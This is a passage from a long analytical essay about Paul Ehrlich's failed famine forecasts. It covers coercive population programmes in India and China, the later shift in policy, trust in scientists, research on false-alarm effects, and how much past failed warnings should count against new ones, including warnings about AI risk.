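| 1952 | John D. Rockefeller III founds the Population Council, and India starts a national family planning programme |
| 1957 | Mao Zedong proposes that China plan its births as it plans factory production |
| 1959 | The Ford Foundation makes its first large family planning grant to India |
| 1965 | China's premier, Zhou Enlai, proposes a national target for population growth |
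| 1966 | India begins paying for sterilisations, and President Johnson uses food aid to press it on population |
| 1968 | *The Population Bomb* |
| 1971 | China sets targets for its compulsory birth limits |
| 1972 | *The Limits to Growth* |
| 1976 | India's mass sterilisation drive |
| 1980 | China enforces the one-child policy nationally |

American foundations had more influence in India than Ehrlich did. The historian Gyan Prakash describes in *The Prehistory of Turkman Gate* how the Ford Foundation placed consultants in the health ministry and paid for much of the family planning programme. In 1965, a Population Council staff member reported hearing from several Indians that their government did whatever the foundation told it to do about family planning. But Indian leaders needed little persuading. In 1940, a planning committee chaired by Jawaharlal Nehru was already worried that the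 lower castes were having too many children.

Coercion also began before the Emergency. From 1966 the central government gave the states 30 rupees for each vasectomy, to divide among patients, staff and recruiters. In Bihar, where famine had left many people destitute, about 100,000 came forward for sterilisation or an intrauterine device in 1966-67, and 200,000 the next year. Prakash argues that people who were sterilised for money during a famine were not choosing freely. In 1970 a Ford Foundation report speculated about compulsory sterilisation and said the problem's urgency "may well warrant action along these lines".

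*Storming the Citadels of Poverty*, a study based on the archive of the official inquiry into the Emergency, likewise finds that the government saw sterilisation as a technical fix for poverty. Alexander's essay overstates Ehrlich's role. It says Ehrlich's ideas led to several million forced sterilisations and counts Johnson among Ehrlich's supporters, although Johnson was pressuring India two years before *The Population Bomb* appeared.

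Connelly's *Fatal Misconception*, a history of the whole population-control movement, traces it to nineteenth-century fears about poor and non-white people having more children than rich white people. He blames an attitude more than any single forecast. In a passage quoted by Times Higher Education, he says the movement's tragic mistake was to believe that planners could judge what was good for other people better than those people could.

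Ehrlich joined a movement that already had money and officials and habitually ignored the people it claimed to help. India would probably have had a coercive programme without him. But he told Air & Space that his book's main contribution was to make population control "acceptable" as a topic of debate. If he was right, he also helped to make compulsion more acceptable, because he recommended it in the book.

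### Can certainty justify coercion?

Some critics, including several who now write about AI, draw a general lesson from this history: people who are certain of a catastrophe can justify almost anything. Suppose a policy does harm *H*, the catastrophe has probability *p* and would cause loss *L*, and the policy would prevent a share *s* of that loss. On a simple count of costs and benefits, the policy is worthwhile if

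H < p × s × L

If hundreds of millions of deaths are nearly certain, almost any harm done to prevent them looks small in comparison. India's planning minister, Asoka Mehta, reasoned this way when he called population growth "the enemy at the gate" and said that in war "some will get hurt".

People who reason like this tend to forget *s*. If Singh and Vincent are right, India's drive prevented hardly any births, so *s* was close to zero. Ehrlich himself said that no crash programme could prevent the famines of the 1970s, so those famines could not justify coercion. In China, a milder policy would have achieved much the same result, so the additional harm brought very little benefit. Many people would add that forced sterilisation is wrong whatever the result of the calculation.

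Alexander approaches the problem through eugenics, the attempt to improve human heredity by controlling who has children. Its founder, Francis Galton, favoured voluntary methods, but American states later sterilised at least 60,000 people by force. One of them, Carrie Buck, had been classed by the state as mentally disabled, though she had made the honour roll at school. In Alexander's dialogue, Adraste argues that people should not discuss even mild versions of eugenics, because it is so likely to lead to such abuses. Her opponent, Beroe, replies that by this standard environmentalism should be ten times as discredited, because its supporters sterilised ten times as many people. Adraste objects that saving whales has nothing to do with sterilising Indians, and Beroe says she wants to make the same kind of distinction for eugenics.

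Beroe concludes that past atrocities should make people wary of similar actions but should rarely put a belief off limits, because a society that bans ideas can no longer correct its mistakes. Alexander says he agrees. On this view, people should judge a warning separately from its proposed remedy. Norman Borlaug shared much of Ehrlich's fear about population but responded by breeding wheat. A warning can be true even if its remedy is cruel, and forced sterilisation in India is not evidence about how much food the world could grow.

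This reply defends the warning but not always the person who gives it. Ehrlich chose to present his forecast as certain and urgent, and used that urgency to argue for compulsion. He compared population growth to a cancer that only "radical surgery" could treat. Readers who believed him had little reason to wait for slower, voluntary methods, even though these worked in much of the world.

### How population organisations changed

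The organisations that promoted population control were slow to object to forced sterilisation. In 1983, when China sterilised more than 20 million people, the United Nations gave its first Population Award to Indira Gandhi and Qian Xinzhong, the minister in charge of China's programme.

White (2016) writes in *China's Population Policy In Historical Context* that by the mid-1990s an approach based on women's health, education and rights had displaced the idea of population control. At a UN conference in Cairo in 1994, governments agreed that family planning should be free of coercion. The next year China banned officials from beating or detaining people who broke the birth limits and from destroying their homes, but it kept the limits, and some local officials continued to use force.

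A History News Network review of Matthew Connelly's book says that population planners were "inexcusably quiet for too long" about forced sterilisation but have since learned from their mistakes. The Breakthrough Institute, a harsh critic of Ehrlich, acknowledges that the main population groups have officially given up coercion and now promote voluntary family planning and women's education. The Sierra Club, whose director asked Ehrlich to write *The Population Bomb*, has closed its population programme. In 2022 it said that contraception and family planning "are not climate mitigation measures".

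## Did environmental scientists lose credibility?

Environmental scientists lost much of their influence over American population policy in the 1980s, but the Republican administration that rejected their advice on population accepted it on the ozone layer. Other scientists continued to honour Ehrlich for the rest of his life. Most Americans still trust scientists, although Republicans trust them much less than Democrats do. Much of that gap opened decades after the predicted famines failed to occur, so party politics explains it better than failed forecasts do.

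### Population policy

In 1977 President Carter asked his officials how the world's population, resources and environment would change by the end of the century. Gerald Barney directed the study, *The Global 2000 Report to the President*, which came out in July 1980. His team wrote that if trends continued, the world in 2000 would be more crowded, more polluted and less stable ecologically. They used government agencies' forecasts instead of World3, but like the Club of Rome, they worried that experts were treating connected problems one at a time. Two agencies could each count on the same land or water, for example, so the team suspected that the forecasts were too optimistic.

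The Global 2000 Report, published in 1980, projected a world population of 6.35 billion in 2000, which was only slightly too high. It was much less accurate on extinction. It warned that the world might lose 15 to 20 percent of its species by 2000, far more than biologists have documented.

Carter lost the election that November, and the Reagan administration had little interest in the report. In 1984 Julian Simon and the futurist Herman Kahn published a reply, *The Resourceful Earth*. They reversed the adjectives in the main conclusion of Global 2000, predicting that the world of 2000 would be less crowded, less polluted and more stable.

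The United States changed its official position on population growth in August 1984, at a United Nations population conference in Mexico City. Ten years earlier, in Bucharest, American delegates had pressed for targets to slow population growth, and many poor countries had objected. Many of those countries now wanted help with family planning, but the American delegation called population growth a "neutral phenomenon". The administration blamed poverty mainly on governments that controlled their economies too tightly, and it dismissed the earlier alarm in Western countries as a wave of anxiety hostile to science and progress. It also announced that it would stop funding foreign private groups that performed or promoted abortion as a method of family planning. Since then, Democratic presidents have lifted this rule and Republican presidents have restored it.

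Simon supplied much of the economic argument in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981), where he argued that free markets turn people's ingenuity into growth. But opponents of abortion probably mattered more to the decision. The political scientists Jason Finkle and Barbara Crane, who studied the conference soon afterwards, traced the new position to an alliance between the anti-abortion movement and free-market conservatives. From 1986 the administration also withheld money from the UN's population fund because of coercion in China, which, like abortion, had nothing to do with whether the famines Ehrlich predicted had occurred.

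Americans had other reasons to lose interest in population growth. The Conversation points out that immigration made up a growing share of the country's growth after 1965, so white liberals who wanted a smaller population risked accusations of racism. By the late 1970s, people in both parties also worried that there would soon be too few workers to support retiring baby boomers. Reagan, who had once dabbled in Malthusian ideas, called people who worried about scarce resources "Doomsday prophets". That label suggests that failed warnings also made concern about population growth easier to abandon.

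Specialists also changed their minds, though less than the politicians did. In 1971 a National Academy of Sciences committee led by the oceanographer Roger Revelle published *Rapid Population Growth*. It concluded that fast growth was holding poor countries back in many ways, including in income, schooling and health, and it urged governments to slow that growth. The economist Allen Kelley later objected that the committee's summary was more alarming than the scholarly papers behind it.

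The Academy's research council returned to the subject in 1986 with *Population Growth and Economic Development*, by a group under the economists D. Gale Johnson and Ronald Lee. The group still thought slower population growth would help most developing countries, and it supported voluntary family planning, but it expected the benefit to be moderate. It considered the exhaustion of minerals a minor problem and attributed much of the harm usually blamed on population to bad policies and to resources that nobody owned.

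The 1986 report was closer to Simon's view than the 1971 one had been, but it did not treat population growth as neutral. It appeared two years after the Mexico City conference, so it cannot explain the administration's decision. Advocates of population control deserved to lose some influence, because economists had found the case for urgency weaker than it had looked in 1971, but the administration went further than the evidence justified.

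### Ozone and the climate panel

The Reagan administration did not ignore environmental scientists' warnings about ozone, which suggests that earlier failed warnings had not discredited the field in general. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the ozone layer. CFCs are so stable that they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. The ozone layer absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, so a thinner layer would mean more cancer.

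The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third, a larger and more sudden loss than anyone had predicted.

Reagan's officials disagreed about what to do. Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, reportedly suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. But the administration's economists calculated that preventing deaths from skin cancer was worth far more than the cost of replacing CFCs, and Reagan backed a treaty. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. The Senate approved it the next year with no votes against, and governments later replaced the cut with a ban.

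The negotiators acted before researchers had settled what was causing the hole over Antarctica. Governments acted on the warning in time to prevent most of the damage, which made it a real self-defeating forecast. A UN assessment published in January 2023 projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

Ozone was an easier case than population. A few chemical companies made most of the CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes. Nobody had to have fewer children or give up refrigerators. The treaty shows that Ehrlich's failed predictions had not made politicians dismiss all environmental warnings. But politicians find a warning easier to believe when the remedy requires little sacrifice, so the treaty is not evidence that they would trust scientists about everything.

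In 1988 the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews published research for governments. Scientists who met at Villach, Austria, in 1985 had urged governments, on their own authority, to start considering a climate treaty. American officials supported the IPCC partly because a panel of governments would have more control over such statements. Scientists write the IPCC's reports, but government delegates approve the summaries line by line. Governments were therefore still listening to environmental scientists, but they wanted a say in how those scientists presented their conclusions.

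### Ehrlich among scientists

Ehrlich's standing among scientists rose after his forecasts failed. In 1990, the year he lost the bet with Simon, he won a MacArthur fellowship and the Crafoord Prize, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives in fields the Nobel Prizes do not cover. He later received the UN's Sasakawa Environment Prize and, in 2009, the Ramon Margalef Award in ecology. The Washington Free Beacon's *Insect-ifying Humanity*, a hostile obituary, lists several of these honours and calls how wrong he was "no less noteworthy". Stanford University's *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026) calls him a giant in evolutionary and population biology.

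Most of this recognition was well founded. Ehrlich had helped found the study of how species evolve together, and the MacArthur Foundation's *About Paul's Work* describes his research on checkerspot butterflies as one of the most thorough studies of any invertebrate population. But the same page calls him a pioneer in alerting the public to overpopulation, without mentioning what he had forecast. It was therefore not always clear whether honouring his biology also meant endorsing his forecasts.

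Ehrlich himself confused the question by tying his own record to that of science. In January 2023 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* interviewed him about extinction, and its presenter said that he might have lived to see "some of his dire prophecies come true". The Washington Examiner complains that the presenter never explained which ones. Ehrlich answered his critics on Twitter: "If I'm always wrong so is science." He argued that other scientists had reviewed his work, including *The Population Bomb*, and that he had received nearly every scientific honour. He admitted to some mistakes "but no basic ones". His defence is weak, because a prize for research on butterflies does not show that he was right about Indian harvests.

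Donella and Dennis Meadows, who co-wrote *The Limits to Growth*, also received honours, with less controversy. She won a MacArthur fellowship in 1994, and he won the Japan Prize in 2009. They had less to explain than Ehrlich, since most of the failed forecasts that critics attribute to the book are misreadings.

Some scientists also kept blaming population growth long after Ehrlich's forecasts had failed. The historian of science Naomi Oreskes recalls in Prickly Paradigm Press' *Why is it so Hard to Talk About Population?* that climate scientists used to answer "Address population growth" when people asked them what to do about climate change. She thought this was the wrong focus, because the main cause is burning fossil fuels. More than half of the carbon pollution in the atmosphere dates from after 1990, when population growth was already slowing.

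### The dispute over the Academy's tribute

On 18 November 2026, eight months after Ehrlich's death, the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) published a tribute to him. According to Demsas, it called Ehrlich a "visionary" and gave one paragraph to *The Population Bomb*, his most influential work. That paragraph said critics objected to the book's tone and its "failed predictions" of famine (the quotation marks are the tribute's). Demsas thinks a reader who knew nothing else about Ehrlich would take him for a butterfly researcher with some interest in people.

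Conservative sites responded at the start of December. *You Won't Believe Who a Top Science Journal Is Honoring* (Bolt, 2026) treated the tribute as a scandal in itself. A day later, Rotter (2026) wrote in *Paul Ehrlich, an Unapologetic, Zero Integrity, Anti-Human*, a post on the climate-sceptic site Watts Up With That?, that Ehrlich only had to say at some point in the last quarter century, "I was wrong. Thank God I was wrong." Demsas followed on 3 December in the liberal magazine The Argument, so the anger was not confined to one party or to people who reject climate science.

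Demsas makes the best argument of the three. She compares the tribute with PNAS's tributes to the physicist Stephen Hawking and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In 1971 Hawking made a prediction about merging black holes that physicists confirmed in 2025. Researchers who repeated a classic experiment by Kahneman and Amos Tversky reproduced most of its results. Demsas argues that a journal that can celebrate scientists whose predictions were confirmed should also deal seriously with one whose predictions failed.

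The quotation marks may be there only to show that the words were the critics'. But the accusation was true, and readers needed to know that. A tribute need not list every mistake, but it should acknowledge the mistaken famine forecast, which was the reason most people had heard of Ehrlich.

Scientists usually judge a colleague by research in the colleague's own field, where Ehrlich's record was excellent, so the affair does not show that biologists believe his forecasts. The public, however, knew him for those forecasts. Mongabay (2026) describes him as both one of the best-known public intellectuals of the environmental age and a "lightning rod". If an institution praises his research and does not mention his forecasts, many outsiders will think it does not care about being wrong.

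### Public trust

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, regularly asks people how much confidence they have in scientists to act in the public's best interests. The table gives the percentage who answered "a great deal" or "a fair amount". Pew groups independents who lean towards a party with that party.

| Date of survey | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
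| April 2020 | 87 | 85 | 91 |
| October 2023 | 73 | 61 | 86 |
| October 2024 | 76 | 66 | 88 |
| October 2025 | 77 | about 65 | about 90 |

Pew published the last of these surveys in January 2026. Scientists are still among the most trusted groups Pew asks about, well ahead of journalists and elected officials. Trust in scientists fell during the Covid-19 pandemic, mostly among Republicans, and has recovered only slightly since.

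Americans are more divided over climate scientists than over scientists in general. Pew found in 2016 that 39 percent of adults had a lot of trust in climate scientists to give full and accurate information about the causes of climate change. The figure was 70 percent among liberal Democrats and 15 percent among conservative Republicans.

The gap in trust between climate scientists and scientists in general is much smaller worldwide. Viktoria Cologna and colleagues surveyed about 72,000 people in 68 countries in 2022 and 2023 and found fairly high trust in scientists, an average of 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. From the same survey, Omid Ghasemi and colleagues put trust in climate scientists at about 3.5.

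The General Social Survey has asked Americans about their confidence in the scientific community since 1973, soon after the two books were published. The sociologist Gordon Gauchat found in 2012 that conservatives went from having the most confidence of any political group in 1974 to having the least in 2010. The share of conservatives with a great deal of confidence fell from 48 percent to 35 percent over that period, while confidence among liberals and moderates hardly changed.

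### Failed forecasts, parties and industry

Ehrlich's forecasts failed publicly. If those failures had been the main reason conservatives lost trust in scientists, liberals and moderates should have lost some too, unless only conservatives were paying attention. Liberals had probably taken the forecasts more seriously, so they had more reason to feel misled.

The timing also suggests a political cause. In Gallup polls from 1997, about half of each party thought that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats and about two-fifths of Republicans thought so. The record of the famine forecasts didn't change in those eleven years, but governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gas emissions, and the parties took opposite sides on it. The arguments over lockdowns, masks and vaccines are an even more obvious cause of the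 fall in Republicans' trust in scientists after April 2020.

Companies with money at stake worked to create doubt. In 1998 the American Petroleum Institute, an oil industry group, and its allies drafted a publicity plan in which victory meant that average citizens recognised uncertainties in climate science. In 2002 the pollster Frank Luntz advised Republicans to keep "the lack of scientific certainty" at the centre of the debate. Geoffrey Supran and colleagues showed in 2023 that the oil company Exxon's own scientists had projected global warming about as accurately as academic researchers had.

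These documents prove what the campaigners wanted, but they don't show how many people changed their minds as a result. Party leaders probably had more effect, because most people take their views on distant technical questions from politicians and commentators they already trust. International evidence supports this. *The Limits to Growth* sold in dozens of languages, yet Cologna's team found lower trust in scientists on the right mainly in North America and parts of Europe, and higher trust on the right in some other countries.

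Failed forecasts still played a part, because campaigners could use them to cast doubt on later warnings. To make an audience doubt a climate projection, it is easier to quote Ehrlich on England in the year 2000 than to explain feedbacks and error bars. The quotation is effective because he did say it, or something close to it. It is hard to say how much such quotations reduce trust, since none of these surveys asked people why they had lost confidence.

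### Do people stop listening after false alarms?

The false-alarm effect, or cry-wolf effect, is the drop in trust or response after a warning that did not come true. Most of the direct evidence comes from weather warnings, which are frequent enough to count.

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested the effect on 354 psychology students. Each student played the manager of a road maintenance company over 60 simulated winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000. Salting was therefore worth the cost whenever the chance of freezing was above 1,000/5,000, or 20 percent. Most students also received advice from a computer, and the researchers varied how readily it recommended salt. The temperature fell to freezing on 18 nights.

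| Chance of freezing at which the computer advised salt | Times it advised salt | False alarms | Freezes it missed | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 1.00 means that students followed the advice no more often than students who never saw it would have matched it by chance. Trust rose as false alarms became rarer, but compliance fell again in the last group, where the computer failed to warn of most freezes. A forecaster can always avoid false alarms by giving fewer warnings, but will then miss more disasters.

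Lowering the false alarm rate from 68 to 64 percent had a measurable effect, but lowering it further to 60 percent made no significant difference. Telling students the probability of freezing helped more. With the 20 percent threshold, it raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and trust from 2.42 to 2.83, although the rise in trust could have been due to chance. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) has a stronger headline than the experiment supports. The article quotes the researchers as calling false alarms "a subtle contributing factor".

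An earlier experiment with the same task gives critics of Ehrlich better evidence, because early errors lowered trust in later, accurate forecasts. Students who saw accurate forecasts from the start rated their trust in them at an average of 2.86 out of 5. Students who first saw 60 nights of forecasts with about twice the error rated the same accurate forecasts at only 2.36. Errors reduced trust less when forecasts included a probability, probably because a person who has heard "30 percent" does not feel deceived when nothing happens.

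### Tornado warnings

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, so if false alarms make people ignore later warnings, the effect should be visible where tornadoes are common. Studies of real tornadoes have had conflicting results.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Casualties of tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in places with more and fewer false alarms | More deaths and injuries where false alarms were more common |
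| Trainor and colleagues | What about 800 people did during recent storms, and false-alarm rates in their counties | Less protective action where false alarms were more common |
| Lim and colleagues | Survey answers from 4,162 people in the Southeast, and false-alarm rates in their counties | No link between actual false-alarm rates and protective action |

The most worrying result is that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher false-alarm rates. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that, after allowing for other differences between tornadoes, a one-standard-deviation increase in an area's false-alarm rate (a typical difference from the average) raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent and injuries by 14 to 32 percent. They measured casualties, which matter more than survey answers, but could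 not observe whether the victims had ignored a warning.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues came closer to observing this in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* by interviewing people within a month of each storm. People in counties with more false alarms took less protective action, but they did not think that false alarms were more common. The National Weather Service doesn't announce that a warning was false, and people define a false alarm in different ways. If residents cannot tell that their county has many false alarms, it is unclear how these could have reduced their trust. Something else about those counties may explain the difference in protective action.

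Lim, Liu and Egnoto's *Cry Wolf Effect?* found almost the opposite. People who thought false tornado alarms were common were more likely to take shelter, and most people thought warnings were more accurate than they are. The researchers concluded that fears of a complacent public may be exaggerated. But their survey was poorly suited to detecting an effect, because nearly everyone in it lived where the false alarm rate was high. The average was 87 or 88 percent, and for about three people in ten, every recent tornado warning in their county had been false.

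Researchers who study other hazards are also sceptical that false alarms make people respond less. *'Deaf Ears'*, a conference paper about Australian bushfires, reports that disaster theorists regard "warning fatigue" as a myth, though some officials still delay warnings for fear of it. On balance, false alarms probably make some people respond less, but the effect is modest, and many people keep responding to warnings that are usually wrong.

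This evidence applies only loosely to Ehrlich. People respond to a tornado warning by spending a few minutes in a basement, while Ehrlich called for taxes on children and an end to food aid. People in tornado country also see some warnings come true, which nobody can do with forecasts of global collapse. And the weather service issues every tornado warning, whereas a climate scientist today may have been born after Ehrlich's famines were due, so his errors can damage that scientist's reputation only if listeners put the two in the same category.

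### Apocalypse with a date

In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since the first Earth Day in 1970, some of them by Ehrlich. The dates of 48 had passed by the end of 2020, and all 48 predictions were wrong (*The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts*, 2021). Fischbeck was just as troubled that so many of the predictions gave a date with no mention of uncertainty.

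A count of 48 failures out of 48 forecasts of the end of the world is less damning than it sounds, because nobody would be left to record a forecast that came true. Whether such a record should make people doubt the next warning is a separate question from whether it does.

The study's more useful finding is that forecasts that mentioned uncertainty had a smaller presence online, and that scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than other people did. The public therefore hears more about the less careful forecasts, often from people with no scientific training. Rode argues that a string of failed forecasts "can undermine the public's trust in the underlying science" (quoted in Labroots, 2021). This is a reasonable suspicion, but he and Fischbeck did not measure trust.

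Ehrlich is the awkward exception because he was a real scientist who talked like the people the study criticises. He believed scientists had a responsibility to speak out, according to Environmental History, and television gave him a far larger audience than his more cautious colleagues had.

Rode and Fischbeck advise scientists to publish frequent short-term forecasts of many climate variables and to state how uncertain each one is, because people will believe a big prediction more readily if the forecaster has already been right about small ones. The laboratory experiments support the advice about uncertainty, but fewer people will see forecasts that follow it.

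### What climate scientists do differently

The Ehrlichs drafted *The Population Bomb* in about three weeks. Hundreds of scientists spend several years writing an IPCC report. They must answer thousands of reviewers' comments and agree on the conclusions. This process sometimes makes the reports too cautious, but it prevents one confident person from speaking for the whole field.

The IPCC also tells readers how sure it is of its findings. In 2000 Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider, Ehrlich's partner in the 1995 offer to Simon, wrote guidance asking IPCC authors to use words with fixed meanings. On the IPCC's current scale, "likely" means a probability of at least 66 percent, "very likely" at least 90 percent and "virtually certain" at least 99 percent. Authors separately rate their confidence in a finding, from very low to very high, according to how much evidence there is and how well it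 agrees. But David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that many people took "very likely" to mean much less than 90 percent, and that printing the numbers beside the words helped.

The system has also let through at least one bad forecast. In 2007 the IPCC reported that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The date came from an environmental group's report and wasn't based on proper research. Other scientists objected, and the IPCC withdrew the claim in January 2010. National science academies then reviewed its procedures and recommended stricter checks. The error resembled Ehrlich's, but the people responsible admitted it and corrected it in about three years.

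Some climate scientists now criticise exaggeration on their own side. RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, has published an essay that calls alarmism "friendly fire on science" and argues that it too can be a form of denial.

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), by Zeke Hausfather and colleagues, compared 17 climate projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the temperatures that followed. Ten matched the observations within the margin of error, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little. One of the 17 came from William Nordhaus, the economist who had attacked World3.

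A climate projection can fail because the model gets the physics wrong or because people emit more or less than the modeller assumed. To separate these, the researchers divided each projected warming, ΔT, by the projected change in forcing, ΔF, which is the extra heat that greenhouse gases and other influences trap. They multiplied the result by the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, F₂ₓ:

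implied warming from doubled carbon dioxide = F₂ₓ × ΔT / ΔF

They then compared this ratio of warming to forcing with the observed ratio. Suppose a model projected 0.3°C of warming per decade because it assumed a forcing increase of 0.6 units, while the world warmed by 0.2°C with an increase of 0.4. The projection was 50% too high, but both ratios are 0.5, so the model correctly represented how much warming a given increase in forcing produces. On this test, 14 of the 17 projections matched observations.

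Climate models' projections of average global temperature have a much better record than Ehrlich's predictions, and a clearer one than World3's, because the warming since 1970 has been large enough to show which models were wrong. Projections of local rainfall, crop losses or migration are harder to make and have been checked less. The good temperature record has not persuaded many doubters, since Republican belief in global warming fell during years when the projections were holding up well.

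The best-known inaccurate projection in the study is one James Hansen of NASA published in 1988. The version he considered most plausible had overestimated warming by about 50 percent by the time of the comparison, mostly because it assumed the air would contain more methane and CFCs than it does. CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases as well as a threat to the ozone layer, so the Montreal Protocol also prevented some of the warming Hansen had projected.

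## How much should a failed warning count against the next one?

A failed warning should make people a little more sceptical of the next one, but two famous failures barely change the odds that the next one is right. A long record of mostly failed warnings would change those odds more, provided it did not leave out the warnings that came true. Nobody has compiled such a record for catastrophes in general, and its failure rate would depend heavily on which warnings it included.

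### Alexander's objection

In 2024 Scott Alexander objected to people who name an old fear that came to nothing and conclude that fears about AI will come to nothing too. He was responding to the example of coffee, which rulers once thought would stir up revolution, but he had heard the same argument made using overpopulation. He replied that other fears came true, and that people ignored some real dangers, such as tobacco and leaded petrol, until these had done great harm. One example of either kind does not show whether a new warning will come true.

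Alexander then looked for a better argument behind the examples and considered two that critics might have in mind. The first, that new technologies rarely go wrong, doesn't apply to overpopulation, which is not a technology. The second, that the world never ends, doesn't answer Ehrlich, who did not predict that everyone would die. Alexander adds that disasters have killed tens of millions of people, and lists the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS. The list supports his case less than it seems to, because a disaster counts only if somebody warned of it beforehand, and hardly anyone foresaw the plague, though many people foresaw the war.

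A single failure can also remind people that experts make mistakes. Alexander thinks this refutes only someone who claims to be completely certain, and he admits that his own side argues the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that a confident denial can be wrong, but it is almost no evidence about AI.

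The last version of the argument Alexander considers treats each failed warning as one piece of evidence among many, whose value depends on how the critic found it. Listeners learn something if a critic picks old warnings at random and most turn out to be false, but they learn nothing if the critic searches for a false one, since everyone already knew that at least one existed. Ehrlich was far from a random choice, because critics chose him for how badly his forecasts failed.

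People who defend warnings also hand-pick their examples. The blogger algon33 argues that many prophets of doom were mocked but right, since machines did put textile workers out of work and coffee houses did shelter revolutionaries, but concedes that these prophets exaggerated the harm and missed the benefits. Hand-picked examples cannot show how often such warnings come true.

### Laplace's rule

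Suppose someone did have a fair list of *n* past warnings, of which *k* came true. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a simple estimate of the chance that the next one will come true:

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

The formula assumes that, before anyone looks at the record, every success rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. This amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which keeps a short run of failures from reducing the estimate to zero.

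Laplace's rule gives 50 percent when there is no record, which is far too high for a forecast of global catastrophe. The last column of the table therefore starts from 10 percent, by adding one imaginary success and nine imaginary failures.

| Past warnings that came true | Laplace's rule | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 50% | 10% |
| 0 of 1 | 33% | 9.1% |
| 0 of 2 | 25% | 8.3% |
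| 0 of 20 | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| 5 of 20 | 27% | 20% |
| 0 of 48 | 2.0% | 1.7% |

If both books count as failures, the record is 0 correct warnings out of 2. That would lower a person's estimate of the chance that a new warning is right from 50 percent to 25, but from 10 percent only to 8.3. Strictly, the record is 0 of 1, because the main conclusion of *The Limits to Growth* is still unresolved. The two books alone are therefore weak evidence against a new warning, except for people who already thought such warnings quite likely to be right.

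The row with 48 failures corresponds to the expired climate predictions that Rode and Fischbeck collected. That row overstates what their list can show, because the rule counts each case as separate evidence. If Ehrlich repeats one mistaken belief about food in a book, a magazine and a television interview, he has made one error, and counting it three times inflates the record of failures.

### Which warnings belong in the count?

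Changing the record from 0 of 20 to 5 of 20 raises Laplace's estimate sixfold, so the choice of reference class matters more than the arithmetic. The same new warning can belong to all of these classes:

| Reference class | What falls in it | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Prophecies of the end of the world | Dated predictions of the Last Judgement | Every date that has passed was wrong |
| Warnings since 1914 that technology would destroy civilisation | Bombing, nuclear fallout, overpopulation, pollution | None has come true, though some have no deadline |
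| Forecasts of worldwide famine | The Paddocks and Ehrlich | Wrong |
| Warnings of death on a large scale | World wars, pandemics, famines | Some came true |
| Early scientific warnings about a particular hazard | Asbestos, radiation, tobacco, ozone loss | Many came true |
| Fears about new inventions | Looms, coffee houses, television | Often partly true, with the harm exaggerated |

Critics of AI risk warnings tend to use the first three classes and defenders the last three. Neither choice is obviously wrong, because an AI risk warning resembles the second class in the size of the disaster it describes and the fifth in coming partly from specialists in the technology.

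A well-designed study faces the same difficulty. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues studied how often countries openly acquire nuclear weapons. They listed plausible candidates in 1988 and again in 1997, and 5 of the 42 entries (12 percent) were countries that did so within 25 years. The lists left out countries like Iceland and Fiji. If they had included all of the world's 200 or so countries each time, the same history would have produced a rate of about 1 percent.

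Lists of warnings that came true are also selective. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* describes fourteen hazards, including radiation, with injuries first reported in 1896, and asbestos, with a credible warning in 1898. The agency chose these cases because the danger was real and governments acted late. The list therefore can't be used to estimate what share of warnings are true, though it does show that people can ignore a true warning for decades.

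The agency later published *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in which Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation of health or environmental risks. They found that only four were clearly false alarms. About a third were real risks, and in another third the evidence was still uncertain.

These figures show that lists of false alarms can be unreliable. They do not support Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that false alarms are rare, because Hansen and Tickner counted a case only if a government had acted and there was high confidence in the evidence of no harm. They excluded the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism because no government had restricted the vaccine. That warning was false and frightened many parents, so it belongs on any list used to judge how often warnings come true.

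### Cases that are hard to classify

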